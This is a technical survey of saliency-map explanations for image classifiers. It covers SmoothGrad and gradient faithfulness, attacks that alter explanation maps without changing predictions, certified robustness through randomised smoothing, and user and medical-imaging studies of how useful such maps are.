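A map that departs from the plain gradient is not always less faithful to the classifier, because the right standard depends on how large a change the user has in mind. In the two-pixel example, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.001 raises the score by about 0.0017. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.002, which is close, while SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.005$ predicts almost no change. But raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.01 lowers the score by about 0.0011. The gradient now predicts a rise of 0.02, and SmoothGrad's prediction of almost no change is much closer. SmoothGrad can therefore be the better guide to the original classifier for a user who wants to know what happens when a pixel changes visibly.

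Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove a bound on how much a SmoothGrad map can change relative to the change in the image. The bound is proportional to the classifier's largest gradient divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the added noise, so doubling the noise halves the bound. It doesn't grow with the number of pixels. The plain gradient of a ReLU network has no such bound. Having one doesn't show that a map is informative, however, because a blank map would satisfy it too.

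They also prove that C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs, gives the same map as SmoothGrad on average if both use the same Gaussian noise. This gives SmoothGrad's scores a clear and useful meaning as the slopes of a linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs on noisy copies of the image. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, overstates the result by taking it to mean that the difference between gradient and perturbation methods is, on average, not meaningful. Ordinary LIME removes whole superpixels instead of adding slight noise, and two methods that agree on average can need very different numbers of samples to reach that average. Galinkin himself notes, citing Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, that perturbation methods give less consistent maps in practice.

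SmoothGrad also usually adds substantial noise, at 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range. This makes the copies visibly grainy, and the network may never have seen such images in training. The straight-line model then describes how the classifier behaves on grainy photographs, which may differ from how it behaves on clean ones.

Bansal and colleagues also worry that smoothing can make different classifiers look alike. They compared SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps of an adversarially trained one. As the number of noisy copies increased, their similarity, measured by SSIM, rose to as much as 1.4 times its starting value. With guided backpropagation, it rose from 0.239 to 0.377. They take this as a sign that cleaning up a map can mislead the user about which network produced it. This is plausible for guided backpropagation, because its maps depend little on the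 later layers. The SmoothGrad result is ambiguous, because SSIM is low whenever one of the maps is speckled and rises when the speckle goes, even if the two networks relied on the same parts of the photograph all along.

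## Attacks that change the map but not the prediction, and certificates against them

Noise and changed settings disturb many maps by accident, but a deliberate change to the image can do much more. It can move the highlighted region to another part of the picture without visibly altering the photograph or changing the prediction. This matters when people act on the map itself, for example when a doctor uses it to decide where to take a biopsy. Some methods now come with a certificate, a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a given part of the map.

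### What the attacks achieved

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) defined the standard version of the problem in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. The attacker knows the network and may change each colour value by at most $\epsilon$. The predicted class must stay the same, and the new map should differ from the old one as much as possible. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on SqueezeNet, a small network trained on ImageNet, using 512 photographs that it classified correctly. They rescaled every map to the same total, so that a map that only became brighter wouldn't count as changed. They then computed the rank correlation between the old and new maps and counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels the two shared.

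At $\epsilon=8$, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, even random changes reduced the average overlap to less than 30 percent for all three methods. Two unrelated rankings of about 50,000 pixels would overlap by about 2 percent. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more by both measures, without changing the predicted class or much affecting the network's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it.

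The figure for random noise overstates how much the maps visibly change. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise mostly kept a map's overall shape and reshuffled scores locally, which is enough to replace many of the top 1,000 pixels in a speckled map. The attack that moved the map's centre of mass produced the most noticeable change, and the distance the centre moved tracked the visible change better than either of the other measures.

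Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder goal, which was to make the altered photograph produce a map chosen in advance while keeping all the class probabilities nearly the same. For each of six methods, they took 100 random ImageNet images and used the map of a different image as the target, so that a picture of a dog, for example, would get the map for a picture of a cat. The methods were the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and Pattern Attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from data and then runs ordinary backpropagation.

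The attack worked against all six explanation methods on VGG-16. The new maps closely resembled their targets, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Tests on three other networks and on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. One altered photograph produced a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". An attacker with full access to the network can therefore choose what the map shows, even if it comes from guided backpropagation or LRP, which barely respond to the later layers.

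### Why the gradient can turn while the score stays put

The prediction depends on the height of the class score, and a gradient map depends on its slope. A surface can be almost level and still have a slope that changes direction every few steps. The simplest model that shows this is a single neuron, which Ghorbani and colleagues also analysed:

$$f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$$

Here $w$ is the vector of weights and $H$ is some smooth function. By the chain rule, the gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. If the image changes from $x$ to $x'$, the gradient changes by

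$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\| = |H'(w\cdot x')-H'(w\cdot x)|\;\|w\|$$

The slope $H'$ can't change faster than the largest value of $|H''|$ allows, so the first factor is at most $\sup|H''|\cdot|w\cdot(x'-x)|$. The product $|w\cdot(x'-x)|$ is in turn at most $\|w\|\,\|x'-x\|$. Together these give

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\| \;\le\; \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

The bound depends on the score's second derivative, which can be large even when the score barely moves. The ripple $0.002\sin(1000\,x_2)$ from the earlier discussion of SmoothGrad never moves the score by more than 0.002, but its second derivative reaches 2,000. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.0016 changes the ripple's slope from 2 to about 0, which is enough to move the second pixel from first place in the map to last.

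As with attacks on the prediction, having more pixels makes the attack stronger, because $w\cdot(x'-x)$ can reach $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If the weights are equal in size and $w$ has length 1, $\sum_i|w_i|$ is the square root of the number of input values, which is about 388 for an ImageNet photograph and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Ghorbani and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 maps harder to attack, but they used a different network there, which may also have affected the result.

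A single neuron can't explain everything, because its gradient always points along $w$. The attack multiplies every score by the same factor, and a rescaled map looks exactly as before. For the ranking of pixels to change, at least two terms have to compete, as they do in a classifier that outputs the larger of two pixel values:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

At (0.501, 0.500) the output is 0.501 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.500, 0.501) the output is still 0.501, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the map highlights the second input instead of the first. ReLU is the extreme case of the bound because its slope jumps at the kink, and no finite value of $\sup|H''|$ covers a jump.

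Dombrowski and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks. All images with the same output as the original form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. If a small step along the surface changes the gradient's direction sharply, the surface must be strongly curved there. They prove that the change in direction is at most the largest curvature times the length of the path along the surface. That path can be much longer than the straight line between the original and manipulated images, so even modest curvature can allow a large change.

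In the one-neuron model, the same direction disturbs both the map and the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that most disturbs the map and the one that most disturbs the prediction, using a deep network and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and describe the two as orthogonal. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, so this shows only that the two weaknesses are unrelated. Still, it suggests that protecting the prediction need not protect the map.

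Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, attacked the maps of an ordinary MNIST network and an adversarially trained one, and measured how many of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter. The overlap was 57.3 percent for the ordinary network and 58.5 percent for the adversarially trained one, although the latter's maps looked better. Training aimed at the maps themselves raised the overlap above 80 percent. However, the attack was strong, changing the image by an L2 distance of 10, or about 0.36 per pixel. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) reports that every explanation method tested had lower sensitivity to small input changes on a robust MNIST network, so robust training may help against small changes and fail against large ones.

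The gradient is correct for both the original photograph and the altered one, so Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the explanation methods are broken. But a doctor who sees only one of the two maps can't know that a scan that looks the same would have produced the other.

### Rounding off the kinks

Since the kinks allow the sharpest turns, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map on a copy of the network in which SoftPlus replaces ReLU. The classifier itself keeps its ReLUs and its predictions. The second derivative of SoftPlus is at most $\beta/4$, so the one-neuron bound becomes

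$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{4}\,\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

and halving $\beta$ halves it. Their theorem for deep networks has the same form, $\beta C$ times the distance along the surface. The constant $C$ depends on all the weights and can be very large, so the theorem explains why smoothing should help but doesn't guarantee anything for a particular photograph.

The table shows what happens to the two-pixel classifier when SoftPlus replaces its ReLU. In the last column, one pixel is clearly brighter, so there is no doubt which pixel sets the output.

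| Activation | Gradient at (0.501, 0.500) | Gradient at (0.500, 0.501) | Gradient at (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| SoftPlus, $\beta=1000$ | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | (1, 0) |
| SoftPlus, $\beta=10$ | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (1, 0) |
| SoftPlus, $\beta=1$ | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.69, 0.31) |

With $\beta=10$, the map no longer flips between the two nearly identical images and is still correct in the clear case. With $\beta=1$, it is just as stable but gives almost a third of the weight to a pixel that could be changed by nearly 0.8 without affecting the output.

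Dombrowski and colleagues find that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well for real networks, where the inputs to the ReLUs can be much larger than in this example. Lowering $\beta$ restored the original map after an attack on the unsmoothed one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but in their tests the resulting maps resembled the target less, and the images were altered as much as before or slightly more. SmoothGrad protected the maps about equally well but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. For a single neuron, the SoftPlus gradient is exactly the ReLU gradient averaged over a bell-shaped noise distribution, so this method, like SmoothGrad, explains a smoothed version of the classifier instead of the classifier itself.

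They remark in their appendix that the gradient maps look more like those of guided backpropagation and LRP as $\beta$ falls. The maps from those methods look clean partly because they lose the influence of the later layers. Given the resemblance, the smoothed gradient may have the same defect, which is a reason to run the randomisation test on it before relying on it.

### Attacks with less access, and on newer models

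Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, show that an attacker can change a classifier's explanation maps without seeing its weights, which outsiders usually can't see. Their attack uses only the predictions and maps that the system returns, and alters the photograph in one step by blending in faint traces of another image. They tested it on ResNet-18 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with images from 500 ImageNet classes. The attack changed plain gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP (a version of DeepLIFT that averages over many baselines) considerably more than Gaussian noise of the same strength. The effect was larger on the transformer.

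Two details weaken the result. Pesce and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two maps and divide by the size of the original map, so doubling every score would count as a 100 percent change even though the displayed picture would be the same. They also varied the strength of the blend from invisible to quite visible, so the largest changes in the maps don't come from the best-hidden attacks. Still, an attacker who needs neither the model's weights nor a long search is a more realistic threat than the one Ghorbani and colleagues assumed, at least where a service shows its maps to users.

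In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attack CLIP, a family of vision-language models that classify an image by comparing it with short texts. CLIP represents each patch of the image by a vector. The maps, which don't use gradients, show how similar each patch's vector is to the text's vector. The prediction uses a separate vector that summarises the whole image, so the patch vectors can change a good deal while the summary vector still gives the same class. In one example, the model kept predicting "bench" while the map moved from the bench to its surroundings.

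On ImageNet, no class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average for any of three CLIP models. The overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack (the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either) was between 0.45 and 0.55. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.45 means that 62 percent of the original patches are still among the highest-scoring. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the overlap was between 0.73 and 0.87, so most of the highest-scoring patches stayed the same. The attack shows that the weakness isn't confined to gradients and that its size varies greatly with the images.

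*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a classifier's outputs on natural images do not determine its slopes in directions that lead away from those images, so someone who controls the classifier can change the map even more.

### Certifying the overlap of the top pixels

A failed attack doesn't show that a map is stable, since a better attack might succeed. Levine and colleagues therefore looked for a guarantee that covers every change up to a given size. They adapted randomised smoothing, which others had developed to certify predictions.

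Suppose a method gives pixel $i$ a score $h_i$ between 0 and 1. The smoothed score is its average over noisy copies of the image:

$$\bar h_i(x)=\mathbb E\,[h_i(x+\eta)],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

If the image moves by a small amount $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies around the new image largely overlaps with the old cloud. No score between 0 and 1, however erratic, can then have very different averages over the two. To make this exact, let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Levine and colleagues prove that

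$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x+\delta))-\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x))\big|\;\le\;\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}$$

The inequality can be applied without knowing the network or how the method computes its scores. In the worst case, one pixel's score falls by the full amount and another's rises by it, so the order of two pixels cannot reverse if they are at least $2\|\delta\|/\sigma$ apart on this scale. For example, a pixel with a smoothed score of 0.90 will stay ahead of every pixel below 0.86 if the change is no longer than a tenth of $\sigma$.

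Guarantees about the order of pairs of pixels give a lower bound on the overlap between the original and new top $K$. Take $K=1{,}000$, and suppose the original top 600 pixels are certain to stay ahead of every pixel originally ranked 1,400th or lower. If one of those lower-ranked pixels enters the new top 1,000, all 600 must be there too, because they rank ahead of it. If none does, newcomers can come only from the 399 pixels originally ranked 1,001st to 1,399th, so at least 601 of the original top 1,000 remain. In both cases, the overlap is at least 60 percent.

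For ordinary SmoothGrad, with each map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the certificate was useless. This was partly due to sampling error. With the usual 50 noisy copies, each of the 150,528 averages could be off by 0.395, so two pixels would have to differ by at least 0.79 for their order to be reliable. With 8,192 copies the error fell to 0.031, but the bounds were still too weak to use, probably because a few extreme values in a gradient map leave the other pixels bunched near zero after rescaling.

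Sparsified SmoothGrad solved this by keeping less information. In each noisy copy, it gives a 1 to the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top tenth, and a 0 to the rest. A pixel's average is the share of copies in which it was in the top group. This spreads the scores out, and it produced useful certificates on ImageNet. When Levine and colleagues attacked a slightly relaxed version on CIFAR-10, it held up much better than SmoothGrad and about as well as the version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients.

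The guarantee covers changes with a total length of up to 0.03, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a whole photograph, that is less than 0.0001 per value, while the smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004.

### Certifying single pixels

A guaranteed overlap of 60 percent doesn't say which 60 percent. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately, and they do it for any method that produces a map. For one image and one method, the procedure is as follows:

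1. Make 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.15$, and compute the map of each.
2. In every map, label the top $K$ percent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. For each pixel, count how often each label occurs.
4. If a statistical test shows that one label occurs with a probability above $\tau=0.75$, certify the pixel with that label. Otherwise abstain.

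A certified pixel keeps its label for every change to the image shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

This follows from the inequality of Levine and colleagues. The label stays in the majority as long as its probability $p$ is above one half, which means $\Phi^{-1}(p)>0$. If $p$ starts at $\tau$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ starts at $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ and falls by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\approx0.674$, so $R=0.15\times0.674\approx0.10$. The guarantee is only that the label keeps its majority. Close to the limit, its probability may have dropped to just above one half, and a new run on the altered image could then abstain.

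A change of length 0.10, the certified radius, alters each value by $0.10/388$, or about 0.0003, when spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In an ordinary image file, an attacker would reach this radius by changing about 650 of the 150,528 values by a single step. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues could change every value by up to 8 steps, a length of up to 12, which is about 120 times the certified radius.

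Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16. They did not use LRP or CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, on ViT-B/16 because neither applies directly to transformers. They computed each method's maps at the input pixels and at the last layer with a spatial layout. They measured the share of pixels that could be certified and whether the maps highlighted the right object. To test the latter, they put four photographs of different classes into a grid and calculated what share of the pixels certified as important for one class fell on that class's photograph. A map that ignores the class would score about 25 percent.

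At the input, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, without using gradients. On ResNet-18, almost no pixels were certified for the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. The few certified for the plain gradient mostly fell on the right photograph, but they were too few to make a usable map. Nearly all methods did better at the last layer, including Grad-CAM and its relatives, although the Grad-CAM family did poorly on the transformer.

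A share near zero doesn't prove that a change of length 0.10 would upset these maps. The test checks whether pixels keep their label under noise of 15 percent of the pixel range, which has a typical length of 58 across so many values. Abstaining means only that this technique can't give a guarantee. The number of copies also limits the technique. When Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.95, no method had any certified pixels left. This was bound to happen with 100 copies, because even if the true probability is exactly 0.95, all 100 agree with a probability of 0.6 percent, which is more than the 0.1 percent error the test allows.

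They conclude that RISE and LRP offer the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by deleting the certified pixels and recording the fall in class confidence. RISE needs 600,000 passes through the network for one explanation, because it uses 6,000 masks for each of the 100 noisy copies. Its masks start as a grid of six by six cells, so its maps are smooth by design. For the convolutional layers of LRP they used the $z^+$ rule, which Sixt and colleagues found to converge towards the same map for every class. LRP can still localise well because a different rule in the final layers can select the right photograph. But the grid test doesn't measure whether the fine detail inside that photograph, such as a fish's eye in one of their examples, has anything to do with the class.

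### What stability costs

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that if a method only minimises sensitivity, its best solution is a constant map. Such a map also gets a perfect certificate. If a program always marks the central half of the picture, every noisy copy produces the same labels, so every pixel is certified at any radius.

Anani and colleagues found something similar in their experiments. At the last layer of the convolutional networks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the most certified pixels of all methods, but they located the right photograph no more often than chance. Their maps were almost constant grid patterns. Anani and colleagues attribute this to max pooling, but there is a more direct reason in ResNet-18, which averages each filter's grid before computing the logits, so the derivative of a logit is the same in every cell. Deleting the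 marked pixels still sharply reduced the network's confidence, probably because the grid pattern itself damaged the image. Judged only on stability and deletion, these maps would have ranked among the best.

Less extreme forms of stability also have a price, which follows from the triangle inequality. Let $a$ and $b$ be two nearby images, and let a map $\phi$ be stable in the sense that $\|\phi(a)-\phi(b)\|\le L\|a-b\|$. Then its errors relative to the gradient satisfy

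$$\|\phi(a)-\nabla f(a)\|+\|\phi(b)-\nabla f(b)\|\;\ge\;\|\nabla f(a)-\nabla f(b)\|-L\|a-b\|$$

In the example with $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the two images are 0.0014 apart, but their gradients are 1.41 apart. With $L=10$, the errors of the two maps add up to at least 1.40, so at least one map is off by 0.70 or more, although the gradient itself has length 1. Whichever method is used, a stable map must differ from the gradient somewhere in any region where the gradient changes direction quickly.

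Whether that makes the map less faithful depends on how faithfulness is defined. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), the measure in Tan and Tian's *Robust Explanation for Free or at the Cost of Faithfulness* (2023) amounts to comparing the map with the gradient if the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. The explanation gap of Mehrpanah and colleagues also uses the gradient as the standard. On such a measure the plain gradient is perfectly faithful by definition, the inequality applies in full, and making the map stable always makes it less faithful when the gradient changes direction quickly.

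A smoothed map can predict the effects of visible changes better than the plain gradient, as with SmoothGrad. One way to measure this is to use the map to predict how the output responds to such changes and add up the squared errors. For the two-pixel classifier, we can raise and lower each pixel by 0.1, starting from (0.501, 0.500) and then from (0.9, 0.1). The squared errors of the plain gradient total 0.020, because near the tie it gives all the weight to one pixel. The smoothed map with $\beta=10$ reduces the total to 0.010. With $\beta=1$ the total rises to 0.014, because the map's predictions are then also wrong at (0.9, 0.1).

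*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* found the same pattern in a real network. Its measure of infidelity is also the squared gap between predicted and actual changes in the output. On MNIST, more smoothing in SmoothGrad steadily made the maps less sensitive. Infidelity first fell and then rose, so beyond a certain point, further smoothing made the maps more stable but less faithful.

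*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) shows that whether stabilising a map makes it more faithful depends on the measure. Its method, MeTFA, applies statistical tests to the maps of noisy images. The stabilised maps were slightly less faithful on traditional measures for some explanation methods, but much more faithful on "robust" measures the paper introduces. The robust measures may well suit a user who wants to know which features matter across small variations of a photograph, but they can't establish whether the map is right about the original photograph.

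A user who wants a certificate can't simply choose the amount of smoothing that gives the most faithful map, because the certified radius determines the noise. At $\tau=0.75$, a radius of 12, enough to cover the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, would require noise with a standard deviation of about 18. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so this much noise would completely obscure the photograph in the noisy copies.

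## Studies of people using the maps and of maps on medical images

A stable and faithful map may still be useless to the person looking at it. Trust in a classifier is warranted only if people rely on it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. The argument for showing doctors saliency maps is that they build trust, but a map that makes people feel more confident in every prediction doesn't build warranted trust, although it can appear to.

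Suppose a classifier is right 80 percent of the time, and a user accepts a share $a$ of its correct predictions and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The share of cases in which the user decides correctly is

$$0.8\,a+0.2\,(1-b)$$

With $a=b=0.7$ this is 62 percent. If a map makes the user more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong, so that $a=b=0.9$, the figure rises to 74 percent, although the user is no better at telling them apart. Accepting every prediction would give 80 percent. A study of warranted trust therefore has to report the two shares separately, or at least include enough wrong predictions.

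### Judging single predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, on Grad-CAM and on three classifiers designed to produce their own explanations. In one task, participants saw a photograph with the explanation of one prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. The class names were hidden, so participants had to rely on the explanation alone. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, participants believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent.

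The small gap between the shares shows that the maps did little to help people spot errors. Kim and colleagues also interpret the high belief in wrong predictions as confirmation bias, but they had no group without maps for comparison. They left out such a group because it would have had no relevant information, but it would have shown how readily people agree with a prediction without that information.

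In a second task, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and tried to choose the one for the correct class. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Participants succeeded 71.2 percent of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly, but only 26.4 percent when it was wrong. When asked instead which class the network had predicted, they were right 53.6 percent of the time on those same wrong predictions. So the maps gave some indication of what the network had predicted, but that doesn't help a user who needs to know that the prediction is wrong.

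Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percent more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9 percent more accurate for a high-risk task such as autonomous driving. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and that such ratings tend to be unreliable. This objection is fair for the confidence ratings but hardly applies to the task of choosing one map out of four.

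Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a group without maps. Their 320 lay participants decided whether a ResNet-34's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a map from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the regions that best preserve the class score. Others saw the output of a salient-object detector, which highlights the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class most similar to the photograph. A third of the test images had correct labels, a third had wrong labels, and a third were adversarial examples, which also had wrong labels.

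| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did better with the similar images than with Grad-CAM or the detector, and the differences among the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with no explanation. For adversarial dog photographs, both heatmaps and similar images tended to make people accept the wrong label. A heatmap would mark a broad region of the dog's body, which looks reasonable for almost any breed.

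Heatmaps helped people on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Nguyen and colleagues weighted their results by how often easy, medium and hard photographs occur in practice. A simple rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8 percent, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8 percent. But heatmaps from the detector, which doesn't use the classifier, were among those that beat the simple rule by about 6 to 8 points. At least some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than explanation, such as drawing attention to the right object in a cluttered picture.

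According to the paper's summary, maps hurt performance on dog breeds compared with the machine alone. This is true of the ordinary dog photographs, but people who saw only the confidence score also did worse than the machine on these. Most participants weren't dog experts, so much of the harm probably came from letting them overrule the network, with or without a map. Participants shown three similar images did slightly better than the machine (82.9 against 81.1 percent).

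In a follow-up with machine-learning researchers, five people used Grad-CAM and six used similar images. The Grad-CAM group was 68.0 percent accurate and the other group 76.7 percent, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The study also provides little evidence about the methods closest to the derivative itself. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. They do cite a study by Chu and colleagues in which Integrated Gradients maps did not significantly improve people's estimates of age from photographs of faces.

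### Finding out what a classifier relies on

Someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier needs to judge the whole model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports a user study in which 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs alongside the predicted breeds and maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

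The median ratings for a sound model were 4 with plain gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. They were 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels, but participants said they rejected it mostly because they could see that the breeds were wrong. The same was true of a model with a randomised top layer and of one shown breeds that were not in its training data.

For the model that relied on the background, most participants said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. The median rating fell to 2 with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps, which thus seem to have made people more cautious for a good reason. With Integrated Gradients the median was 3, the same as for the sound model. With every method, some participants still recommended the faulty model.

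Participants who know dogs may have had little need for the maps, and the paper acknowledges that people might use maps more on a task where they can't judge the labels themselves. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the study with a trained network in place of the participants. This simulated user could detect the defect from the prediction alone, but its accuracy with saliency maps was only 50 to 65 percent. This suggests that the maps contained little usable information about the defect, at least for that network, so the participants may have missed little by not paying attention to them.

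Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested understanding more directly. If a map teaches people how a classifier works, they should be able to predict its output on new images. In each of three rounds, the 1,150 participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and maps, then predicted its output on seven new images without maps. Maps at this stage could have given away the predicted class without explaining anything. For comparison, one group trained without maps, and another trained with maps that marked visually striking regions and did not depend on the classifier.

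The three tasks involved a husky-and-wolf classifier that relied on the background, a classifier for two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart, and an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Maps seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
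|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

The husky task provides the best evidence that maps can help people. In its last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the classifier's output correctly 84.1 percent of the time, against 62.9 percent for those without maps. Maps unrelated to the classifier didn't help, so closer attention alone doesn't explain the gain. The result also agrees with the experiments on planted backgrounds, in which the maps highlighted the background.

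No method helped on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not which feature of that part did. If the map marks the snow behind a wolf, the rule is obvious, but if it marks a fox's ears, the user still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour mattered. Their explanation is supported by their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. It is plausible, but with only three tasks, the correlation could reflect some other difference between the tasks. For example, the fox network may not have followed a rule simple enough for users to learn from 15 images.

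Colin and colleagues also found that the maps that did best in a deletion test were not the most useful to people, and that higher-scoring maps may even be less useful. A good benchmark result is therefore no substitute for a user study. The finding doesn't show that faithful maps are useless, because deletion tests are themselves a doubtful measure of faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues found that measures of how well a map locates the object also predicted people's accuracy poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.22.

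A person can predict a classifier's output without knowing when to trust it. Someone who has learned that a classifier relies on snow can work out that it will fail on a husky in snow, but only because they can recognise a husky themselves. A doctor who needs the classifier's help with a difficult scan may be unable to check its answer this way.

### Where the maps fall on chest X-rays

Medical researchers often use saliency maps to show where a disease is, although the classifier only learned whether it is present. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods for this purpose. They used about 10,700 chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse, and about 14,900 labelled for pneumonia. They measured how well each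 map's high scores picked out the pixels inside the marked region, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst map (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all marked regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row comes from a single picture, used for every patient, that shows only where the disease tends to be. XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over whole regions, was the only method to beat this picture significantly on either dataset. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad located the disease better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained.

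Arun and colleagues also applied the weight randomisation test. XRAI failed it on both datasets, so the method that located the disease best was not reliably sensitive to what the network had learned. Guided backpropagation passed on both, although it had failed in the original experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. This may be because the threshold was easy for it to meet. A method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less alike than its maps of two different patients. Chest X-rays all show much the same ribs and lungs, so a method that partly redraws the image will give similar maps for different patients.

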